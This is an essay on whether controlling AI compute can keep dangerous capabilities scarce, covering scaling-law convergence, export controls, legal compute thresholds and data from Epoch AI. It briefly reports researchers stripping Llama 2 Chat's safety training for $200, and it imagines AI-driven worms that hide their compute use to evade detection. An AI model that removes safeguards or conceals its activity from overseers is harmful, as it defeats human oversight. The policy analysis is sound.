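Gundlach and colleagues put the difference in loss in practical terms by calculating how much text an ideal observer, who sees the probability that each model assigns to each word, would need to tell which model is better. With a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. The models become harder to tell apart, but 220 tokens is only a paragraph or two, so "indistinguishable" is a rather loose description, although a human reader would need much more text.

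They also looked for convergence in real data. On a public leaderboard, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use had come close to the best models on MMLU-Pro. But a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train. When they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. They called the data inconclusive, and so far the case for convergence in training rests mainly on the formula.

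The formula applies to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it also applies to models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, because such models can acquire skills that the text does not contain. This is a serious limitation, because developers now rely on both methods for their best models. A tiny difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in ability. For example, little text involves arithmetic, so a model that has learned to add may have almost the same loss as one that has not.

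If the argument is right, it undermines the strongest part of Pilz and colleagues' reply, the claim that poorer developers will not reach the frontier. They would never match the leader's compute but would get nearly the same model. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limiting compute may not keep even frontier capabilities from becoming common, and that governments might have to regulate data, algorithms or research results instead.

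### Which measure of performance matters

The table above can also support the opposite conclusion, that the leader is pulling away, if the two models are compared by ratio rather than by difference. The difference in loss shrinks to almost nothing, but the ratio between their reducible losses grows without limit. After ten years, the meek model's reducible loss is about seven times the leader's.

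All three researchers returned to this a year later, with two colleagues at MIT, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually disappears, and "mighty" if it does not. They prove that any measure with an upper limit is meek, since both developers approach the same limit. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof requires the measure to behave smoothly. Few useful measures grow that slowly.

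The difficulty is that the same ability often has both kinds of measure, as Tucker and colleagues had noticed in 2020. A system that does a task correctly 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, and one that is correct 99.9% of the time completes 999. That improvement adds less than one point on a test scored out of 100, but it is tenfold for someone who wants to leave the system unattended.

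The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. If a task consists of many independent steps and a model fails at 1% of them, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. If it fails at 0.1%, it has an even chance of completing about 690. The research organisation METR measures something similar called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

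Fogelson and colleagues drew both kinds of curve from METR's early data, assuming that the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months and that a developer on a fixed budget moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. On tasks that take a human one hour, their formulas put the leader about 34 percentage points ahead between three and four years after GPT-4, and less than three points ahead after ten years. But the same assumptions give the leader a time horizon of about 14,000 hours in that tenth year, or several working years, and the other developer one of about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks. They present these curves as stylised illustrations rather than forecasts, and a trend extrapolated that far is unreliable.

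For compute governance, it therefore matters whether a harm requires only a fixed level of skill or grows with ability. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement adds little danger. Fogelson and colleagues expect developers with small budgets to reach such capabilities eventually, so that limits on compute only delay them. In a cyberattack, by contrast, a more capable attacker can break into more computer systems at once and adapt faster to the defenders. A developer with far more compute may keep a lasting lead in capabilities of this kind.

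### Whether the leaders can keep a useful lead

One answer to the argument from diminishing returns is that the leaders will keep spending more. After DeepSeek's efficient models led commentators to predict lower demand for chips, Epoch AI published an essay predicting higher demand. A better algorithm raises the performance a company can expect from a very large training run, which makes the run a better investment. According to the essay, spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era, while algorithms improved rapidly. The essay also argues that the main innovations in DeepSeek-V3 should work at larger scales than DeepSeek could afford, and so should help the leaders too. Distillation, by contrast, mostly makes existing performance cheaper.

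Mertens and colleagues likewise found that the best models owed their lead mainly to spending. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's score in the first year of their data and 88% in the last period, when the best model was GPT-4.5. They found no sign that clever methods alone could take a developer to the frontier.

Still, rising budgets are not a sufficient answer to Gundlach and colleagues, in whose analysis the leader already increases its spending 3.6-fold every year and loses its advantage anyway. Spending preserves the lead only on measures that have no upper limit, and it has to pay for itself. If customers care mostly about tasks that cheap models do nearly as well, the leaders will have less reason to finance the next run, and the gap in compute will narrow too. Epoch AI cites the precedent of computing equipment, which rose to about 1% of American economic output by 2000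 before its share fell as the market filled up. The essay expects AI to escape this pattern if it can replace human workers on a large scale, since further improvements would then be worth paying for, but it is uncertain whether future models will be able to do this.

Another answer is that a small gain in performance can push a model past an important threshold. Pilz and colleagues mention three-digit addition, which language models could barely do until they reached a certain size. Tucker and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which are worth very little until they are safe enough to sell. If an improvement takes only the richest developers past such a threshold, cheaper technology can concentrate an industry.

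How much a 19% lower loss helps depends on the task. Fogelson and colleagues use a simple approximation in which the chance of getting an entire answer right is e^(−L × T), where L is the reducible loss per token and T is the number of tokens. For an answer of 100 tokens and a loss of 0.02, the chance is 14%. A 19% reduction in loss raises it to 20%, and the 48% reduction that follows from the Chinchilla exponent raises it to 35%. These gains are useful, but they hardly amount to a sudden new ability. Others will also later cross any threshold that the leader crosses this year, so the leader stays usefully ahead only if there is always another threshold worth crossing.

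The best answer, at least for some uses, is that performance relative to a rival can matter more than performance itself. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), programs trained to play the board game Hex won about two-thirds of their games against opponents with half as much training compute. The same result would follow if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. In that contest, a player with 64 times as much compute as its opponent would win 64 games out of 65. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. The advantage can disappear once both sides play almost perfectly, but few real contests are simple enough for anyone to play that well.

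Pilz and colleagues expect the same of financial trading and lawsuits, where being slightly better than the opponent can decide who gets the money. The same could be true of computer security if attackers and defenders both use AI models. But many harms do not involve a contest that the leader could win. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

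## The second reply: compute controls work for a limited time

If a weak model is enough to design a toxic agent, the stronger models at leading companies offer little protection. For such harms, advocates of compute governance make the more modest argument that chip controls delay the spread of a dangerous capability, and that the delay is worthwhile if governments and developers prepare for its end. They concede that cheaper chips and better algorithms will eventually make the controls ineffective, so the strength of the argument depends on how long the delay lasts and what anyone can do in that time.

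### The interview of June 2023

Rob Wiblin put this problem to Heim in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published in June 2023. Heim, by then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguished the claim that governments can control chips from the claim that they can control AI by controlling chips. He said the second claim would fail if someone found an algorithm that let everybody train GPT-4 on a smartphone.

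At the time that seemed far off. Heim estimated that fewer than ten data centres in the world could train the largest models, and that fewer than 100 organisations, probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months, at a cost of several million dollars. He thought regulators could start with voluntary commitments from so few organisations and later enforce the rules through the cloud companies that rent out chips. He also wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. Cloud companies promise not to look at what their customers compute, but they know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge for it. Heim thought this information would already be very useful.

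Wiblin accepted that such rules could work for the next couple of years, but objected that, on current trends, people would be able to train really dangerous models on their home computers in about ten years. He asked when an individual could train GPT-4, which had reportedly cost over $100 million, with about $100,000 worth of hardware. Heim estimated seven to eight years, assuming that better algorithms halve the necessary compute every year and that price-performance doubles every two years. Those assumptions give 6.6 years, because a thousandfold fall in cost takes about ten halvings and the two trends together halve the cost 1.5 times a year.

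Heim doubted that it would happen so fast. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress came from image recognition, new ideas might become harder to find, and the leading companies' secrecy meant that an individual would not know how to build GPT-4. Memory was another obstacle, because the largest models took up half a terabyte or more and a data-centre chip held at most 80 gigabytes. Someone who could afford the computation would still need at least seven chips just to store the model.

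Wiblin replied that such obstacles add little time when costs fall exponentially. If training turned out to be four times harder than expected, the delay would be another year or two. His choice of a $100,000 budget also made his case harder, since many organisations can spend $1 million or $10 million. The table shows how long after 2023 each budget would become sufficient, assuming Heim's two-year doubling for hardware and three of the rates of algorithmic progress discussed above.

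| Budget for repeating GPT-4 | Algorithms improve 1.6 times a year (Gundlach) | 2 times a year (Heim in the interview) | 10 times a year (Ho's guess in 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.8 years | 2.2 years | 0.9 years |
| $1 million | 5.6 years | 4.4 years | 1.7 years |
| $100,000 | 8.5 years | 6.6 years | 2.6 years |
| $2,000 | 13 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |

The last row, roughly the price of a gaming card, agrees with Wiblin's ten years if Heim's rates are right. But it includes only the cost of the arithmetic, and a single gaming card could not hold a model of that size. The uncertainty about algorithms affects the result far more than anything else in the calculation. Because of it, controls could last long enough to build new institutions or expire before a legislature has finished debating them.

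Wiblin concluded that compute governance had "a five- or 10-year era" ahead of it. After that, governments would have to restrict hardware much more heavily, gather it in central places where they could watch it, or accept that everyone would have such models.

Heim agreed that controls could not stop access forever, but it is unclear how long he expected them to work. He said "a couple of more years" and then "more than this 10, 20, 30", which could mean a few years on top of Wiblin's ten or several decades. The introduction to the interview gives a figure of "a decade or two" for the home computer. Heim's reason was that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, faster than anything that reduces the compute a model needs. That is a good reason to think a hobbyist will not train the best model of the day, but Wiblin had asked about GPT-4, and growth in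 the largest training runs does not delay the point at which a hobbyist can train it.

Earlier in the interview, Heim said that export controls become exponentially more effective over time. A country stuck with old chips must keep doubling its clusters to make up for other countries' better chips, and double them again because those countries' clusters are growing too. This is consistent with a time limit on controls, because Heim was talking about keeping up with the frontier, not reproducing GPT-4.

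### What proponents conceded in 2024

Eight months later, Heim and 18 co-authors included these limits in their case for compute governance, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). They write that compute governance works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They add that long-run trends are slowly weakening all three conditions, so training a model to a given level of performance becomes somewhat harder to govern every year.

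Sastry and colleagues think the damage depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more, which leads back to the reply that the leaders move ahead. They think that reply holds only if further scaling keeps improving capabilities. They also expect controls to provoke evasion, because buyers who cannot get the best chips have a reason to collect many worse ones, and a country in that position has a reason to build a supply chain that the United States cannot cut off. They do not rule out that someone will train large models on many linked gaming cards, in which case governments may have to rely more on other tools.

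Several of the paper's co-authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would affect. In a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and two other co-authors call it healthy to suspect a bias towards AI developers. But in saying that compute controls work for a limited time, the paper concedes a weakness in its own proposal.

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (March 2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could train frontier models with about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. Counting better algorithms as extra compute, the increase would be about a millionfold.

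Suppose this projection comes true in 2030, GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, and price-performance doubles every 2.07 years, so that a FLOP costs about a tenth of what it did in 2023. A frontier training run would then use about 1,000 times as many FLOP as GPT-4 and cost around $10 billion, which only a few companies and governments could pay. Training a model as good as GPT-4 would take a thousandth of the FLOP that GPT-4 used, at a tenth of the price per FLOP, and so cost about $10,000. The dollar figures depend on these assumptions, but the projection implies both that frontier training gets more expensive and that matching GPT-4 gets cheaper.

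CNAS (2024) announced the report with the headline that models would be "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030". This is misleading because the millionfold increase is in effective compute, which is an input. If reducible loss falls as C^−0.05, a millionfold increase in effective compute only halves it.

### Lowering the threshold

The most direct way to prolong control is to tighten the rule as technology improves. Shavit suggests in an appendix that regulators could compensate for better chips and algorithms by gradually extending enforcement to smaller quantities of specialised chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, proposed a stricter rule the same month in a TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone, including governments and militaries, may use to train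 an AI system. The ceiling would fall over the years to offset more efficient algorithms.

The ceiling would have to fall quickly. Suppose it starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-4, and halves every year to match Heim's rate of algorithmic progress. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days does about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The last column of the table starts from a price of $30,000 per H100 and assumes that price-performance doubles every two years.

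| Years | Ceiling | H100s that could reach it in 100 days | Price of equivalent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | $88 million |
| 5 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 91 | $480,000 |
| 10 | 10²² FLOP | 3 | $2,700 |

At first the rule applies to a few dozen organisations. After five years it also applies to university laboratories and small companies, and after ten to anyone with an expensive gaming computer.

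Inspections also get harder, because inspectors must visit more owners and sample more chips at each. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors must sample ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) chips to catch a forbidden run with probability p, where q is the fraction of the owner's chips used in the run. This assumes that every chip involved kept a record. For a 95% chance of detection at an owner with 100,000 chips, a run on 10,000 of them requires a sample of 29, while a run on 100 requires about 3,000. The sample roughly doubles each time the number of chips in the run halves.

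Shavit would not keep lowering the ceiling until it covered small training runs. Enforcing rules on those runs at the hardware level would mean surveilling and policing citizens' personal computers, which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Sastry and colleagues also want to exempt consumer hardware. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules on them affect few people. Lowering the ceiling to cover consumer hardware would give up this advantage. Proponents who accept Shavit's ethical objection have to stop lowering the ceiling at about the point where Wiblin's problem begins.

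In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Heim described a way to postpone that point. Most AI companies already rent their chips or work with a cloud company. A cloud company can cut off a customer who does something dangerous, but a chip is hard to recall once it has been sold. Governments could encourage renting and keep the largest collections of chips in secure data centres. The extreme version would be an international "compute bank", modelled on proposals for a nuclear fuel bank, though Heim did not say that it was a good idea. Wiblin worried that so much monitoring and concentration could help an authoritarian government. Centralising chips this way would also not cover the gaming computers in people's homes.

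Yudkowsky was willing to accept much greater risks. He wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear exchange if that is what it takes to prevent large training runs. This follows from his premise that the alternative is extinction, which few of the people who want compute governance to reduce misuse share. He also wrote that humanity was not on track to become much better prepared. If he is right, a delay will help little unless people use the time differently.

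Under a fixed compute ceiling, however, capabilities can still grow. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models would keep improving if nobody could get more compute. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they separated improvements that help at any scale from those that need a large scale. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs. They estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, but classed it as an improvement that needs large scale.

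They then trained small language models at two sizes. The improvements that should work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. Those that should need scale made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones. A 3.5-fold gain would offset almost two years of reductions in a compute ceiling that halves annually. However, the models were tiny and the techniques were already published, so the experiment does not show how quickly new techniques would appear under a ceiling.

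Sanderson and colleagues also point to DeepSeek-V3, which was trained under export controls, on worse chips and with about an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1, a comparable model from Meta. Even so, a strict ceiling might slow the search for better algorithms. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers use compute to test many designs, and that some insights may only appear at large scale. They add that a ceiling would increase the reward for efficient algorithms, but that developers already have very strong reasons to look for them. A ceiling would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it, but there is no good estimate of the size of the slowdown.

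### Using the best models for defence

Heim put more hope in using the time to prepare defences. Cheaper compute also improves the leaders' models, so he expected regulated companies and governments to have better systems than criminals. A future GPT-5 might protect society from the many copies of GPT-4 that everyone else would have by then. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that watch the internet and intervene when someone starts doing something dangerous.

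Wiblin applied the idea to computer worms, programs that break into one computer after another and copy themselves. The worms of the 1990s and 2000s exploited one or a few flaws and stopped spreading once people fixed those flaws. A worm that ran on a skilled AI model could keep finding new ones. The obvious defence is for a company like Google to train such a model first, then find and repair the flaws. Wiblin thought that nobody might do this in time, or that defenders might find the flaws but have too few system administrators to install all the updates, while an attacker would need only one flaw that somebody had missed.

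Heim was more optimistic about detection. Data centres try to use at least 80% of their capacity, so a worm that needed a lot of computing power would push out other work and somebody would notice. People discovered malicious cryptocurrency miners on their laptops in a similar way, when the fan turned on for no apparent reason. But the miners' developers then limited their programs to about 20% of the processor, and an AI worm could hide the same way. Heim also wanted data centres to have an emergency off switch, which operators dislike because customers pay them for uninterrupted service.

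His colleague Markus Anderljung had suggested that a developer should disclose the flaws its new model can exploit and release the model only after people have fixed them. Wiblin thought a fixed notice period, perhaps of one or six months, would give people a stronger incentive to act. These proposals are the most concrete use for the time that compute controls provide, but that time has to be long enough for people to fix the flaws. If hospitals take six months to update their software, a two-year lead over attackers is useful, but a lead that ends after three months because someone publishes the weights is too short.

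Defence is least promising against threats that can't be patched. A better model may design a vaccine faster than a worse model designs a pathogen, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. Heim acknowledged that attackers have a very large advantage in certain kinds of attack. He also compared dangerous models to guns, which many people can buy and few use to kill. The comparison works when each misuse does limited harm, as with fraud. It is much less reassuring for a capability that would let one person harm millions, which is the kind that justifies controlling chips.

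Even a successful defence would carry risks. Attacks by AI systems could happen too fast for people to follow, so the defending systems would have to act on their own, with the authority to shut down other people's computers. The introduction to the interview describes this prospect as "more terrifying than reassuring". Wiblin called it about the most dangerous use of AI there could be, but thought going without it was dangerous too.

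### Restricting particular capabilities

Governments could also stop trying to keep general models scarce and focus on the few abilities that worry them most. Shavit's scheme allows this because one rule can combine the amount of compute, the kind of training and a test score. For example, if a developer used more than a set number of FLOP to train a model to write code by trial and error, the rule could require the model to score below a limit on a hacking benchmark.

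Such a rule leaves harmless models alone, so regulators could apply it to smaller training runs with less protest. But they would still have to find those runs, and a model with a narrow ability often takes far less compute to train than a general one. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do the training computation for the protein model AlphaFold in three days. Sastry and colleagues say compute governance could be ineffective against models of this kind, or would burden many harmless projects of the same size.

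Dangerous abilities can also come from modifying a finished model. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the open-weight model Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU. Afterwards the model answered most requests for harmful information. No threshold for training compute could sensibly cover $200 worth of fine-tuning, so the restriction would have to apply earlier, when the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

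The most recent proposals for buying time define the limit by capability. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when developers in a country, or in the world, build AI systems above a specified level of capability. Better algorithms do not make such a limit obsolete, because it is not set in FLOP. But a regulator would have to measure capability, which is possible only once a model has been at least partly trained. Before then, compute is still the easiest way to tell which developers to watch.

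### Compute thresholds in law

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first real example of a compute threshold. Companies had to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was only 10²³, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon. The lower threshold was meant to restrict this one dangerous capability, but AlphaFold would not have reached it, since its training used only about a thousandth of that amount.

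The order also covered computing clusters in a single data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of its peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. No developer had yet trained a model with that many operations.

Sastry and colleagues wrote that 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million to rent, far more than any start-up or university laboratory could afford. Their own assumptions, 30% of an H100's peak speed and $5.60 an hour, imply a cost of about $520 million. At that rate, $100 million pays for the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that they attribute to GPT-4. The higher cost strengthens their point, because small developers would take longer to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. If price-performance doubles every 2.07 years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would still cost about $18 million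 ten years later.

A fixed threshold also soon becomes too high, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, a model trained just below 10²⁶ operations in 2028 performs as well as one trained with 32 times as much compute in 2023. President Biden's 2023 executive order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Sastry and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued and before it was clear whether the department could keep the threshold up to date.

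The European Union's AI Act, which the Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has additional duties, such as testing the model for serious risks, but can argue that the model doesn't belong in this class. The European Commission can also add models that used less compute. This power matters because DeepSeek-V3 came close to the frontier with only about a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

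The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. It does not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold, and one number cannot serve both of the law's possible aims. If the concern is a fixed capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The growth of the frontier is a reason to raise it if the law is supposed to cover only the few most advanced models, because otherwise more and more ordinary models will exceed it.

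Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, still consider training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. A regulator who uses compute as a first filter can tolerate some errors that would be serious in an outright ban. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that regulation will become more diffuse and complex once scaling up the initial training run no longer marks the frontier.

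American states have mostly tried to exempt small developers from such rules. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Starting from $520 million in 2024, the price of 10²⁶ operations falls below $100 million in about five years. After that, the cost test alone would have determined which models the bill covered, and runs of that size costing less than $100 million would have been exempt.

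California's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. New York's RAISE Act also combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for going further by aiming frontier regulation at large developers rather than models.

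As chips get cheaper, a compute threshold covers more and more small companies. A revenue test solves this problem by exempting them from the strictest rules, even if they train a model that would have worried the legislature when only the largest companies could afford it. A company that waits for prices to fall and stays small has lighter duties, and a criminal group is unlikely to report its revenue at all.

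## What has happened to access and to the frontier since 2023

A revenue test makes a difference only if small companies train models above the compute threshold, and by mid-2025 hardly any had. Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the EU's threshold. GPT-4, the first model of this size, took about twice that much compute.

### Who can train a model of GPT-4's size

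Twelve developers trained the 33 models:

| Developer | Country | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 |
| Meta | United States | 2 |
| xAI | United States | 2 |
| Inflection AI | United States | 2 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 |
| Mistral AI | France | 2 |
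| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

American companies account for 26 of the models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone for 19. None of the twelve developers is the kind of small actor that critics of compute governance worried about. Half of them, including Google and the Saudi oil company Aramco, are very large companies. Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu come closest to being small, but they are start-ups that had raised enough money for a training run of this size. No university or volunteer group is on the list. The number of developers falls to eight if the threshold is raised to GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the estimates for Inflection, Nvidia, Huawei and Aramco are lower.

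The count is rough. Epoch had good information, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data, for only nine of the models. For many others, it estimated the compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Errors of that size could remove some models from the list or add others. Epoch names 22 models that it thinks fell short of the threshold but cannot rule out. The search relied on published releases and public leaderboards, so it would have missed any model that its developer kept secret.

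There does not seem to be a full later count of developers. A table that Epoch AI published in May 2026 adds at least one, the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max took perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2025. Developers must notify the European Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP that they offer in the EU. A public register of those notices would give a more reliable count than leaderboards.

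Smaller training runs have spread much further. According to an October 2024 copy of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, two models had exceeded 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, and another 94 probably had. This threshold is about a third of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, over half of the known models above this threshold come from the United States and a quarter from China, whose share has been growing.

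Cheaper chips explain only part of this spread. If price-performance doubles every 2.07 years, a run that cost $100 million when GPT-4 came out would still have cost about $47 million in June 2025. Few organisations can spend $47 million on one experiment but not $100 million. Most newcomers at GPT-4's scale must therefore have got there because investors gave them more money. The objection describes falling hardware costs, not growing investment, which could stop if investors lose interest.

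### Matching GPT-4 with less compute

A count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP measures who can afford a fixed amount of computation. It says little about who can reach GPT-4's level of performance. Epoch's table allows a rough comparison, because it gives each model a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
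|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | no estimate | 159 |

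DeepSeek-V3 clearly beat GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute. Gemma 2 9B came close with about a fiftieth. It scores six points below the original GPT-4 but only two points below the version OpenAI released in June 2023, and that two-point gap is within the margin of error. Gemma 2 9B's training computation would take 126 H100s a hundred days at 40% of peak speed, which would cost about $600,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

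Thousands of organisations could afford that price, but Google was not among the actors people had in mind, and it could draw on its own larger models and years of research. It is unclear whether a group with $600,000 but without those resources could do the same. Epoch AI estimates from data on frontier models that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. After three years at that rate, matching GPT-4's performance would take about 10²³ FLOP, or 28 H100s running for a hundred days. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that many algorithmic savings appear only at large scale, the estimate is too optimistic for small developers.

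Nobody seems to have counted how many developers have matched GPT-4 with models they trained from scratch. That count would test the objection much better than the list of large models does. It would have to exclude developers who only fine-tuned someone else's weights, and it should probably treat models trained on a larger model's output separately.

### How far the leaders have moved

The leading developers' training compute has grown about as much as Pilz and colleagues expected. Grok 4 took an estimated 24 times as much as GPT-4, released 28 months earlier. That is a doubling every 6.1 months, almost exactly the rate Heim and his collaborators had found for the years up to 2021. Over the same 28 months, the compute that a fixed budget could buy grew only about 2.2 times. A developer who could just afford GPT-4's training run in 2023 could therefore afford about an eleventh of Grok 4's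 on the same budget in 2025. The growth rates that researchers assumed in 2023 imply the same gap.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it rests on the models of one company, xAI, which does not publish its training compute. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. For the previous model, Grok 3, *Compute-intensive models*, a table of the largest training runs, estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate is based on the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on xAI's statement that Grok 3 took about 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. The cluster, at least, was about six times as large as the one Meta had used for Llama 3.

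GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scores slightly higher, but its estimated training compute is only about three times GPT-4's. Measured against GPT-5, the developer with the fixed budget has fallen behind by a factor of 1.4 instead of 11.

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. Epoch's estimates for the two are almost equal, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. However, Epoch inferred the GPT-4.5 figure from benchmark scores, a method that gives too low an estimate for a model that scores badly for its size. That may have happened here, since many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. Neither figure is firm enough to prove that GPT-5 took less compute, but OpenAI evidently did not need a larger training run to produce a better model, which is a problem for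 anyone who measures the frontier in FLOP.

### Why training compute has become a worse measure

Until 2024, AI developers spent most of a model's training compute on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI and its rivals now also use their chips for a long stage of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. The result is a "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

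Reinforcement learning makes training compute hard to estimate from outside. An outsider who knows a model's parameter count and the number of tokens in its training text can estimate pretraining compute by multiplying the two together and then by six. For reinforcement learning, the outsider would also have to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were and how many the developer used for training, which companies rarely publish. Benchmark scores don't help much either. Epoch AI declined to infer the compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores because the relationship between training compute and performance may be different for reasoning models.

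Even a correct total of training compute would be a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be, because a trillion FLOP of reinforcement learning may improve a model far more than a trillion FLOP of pretraining, at least while the method is new. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. The training total also leaves out compute spent at run time. A reasoning model that writes ten times as much before it answers uses roughly ten times as much compute for that answer, and often does better. Two developers with equally large training runs can therefore offer quite different abilities, depending on how many chips they can devote to each user.

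A threshold for training compute misses the part of a model's capability that comes from compute at run time, but a developer who needs a lot of run-time compute still needs many chips. This need for chips does less to stop a criminal group, which has to run the model only for its own use.

Public estimates have also become scarce. Epoch's table of May 2026 lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the leading closed models of that year, and there seem to be no reliable figures elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months after Grok 4. The leading companies could settle this by publishing the compute used for each stage of training.

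### Spending since GPT-4

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of its findings, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, about a 90-fold increase at an annual rate. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In the same quarter, Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped computing power equal to about 2 million H100s, roughly a tenth of the worldwide total in May.

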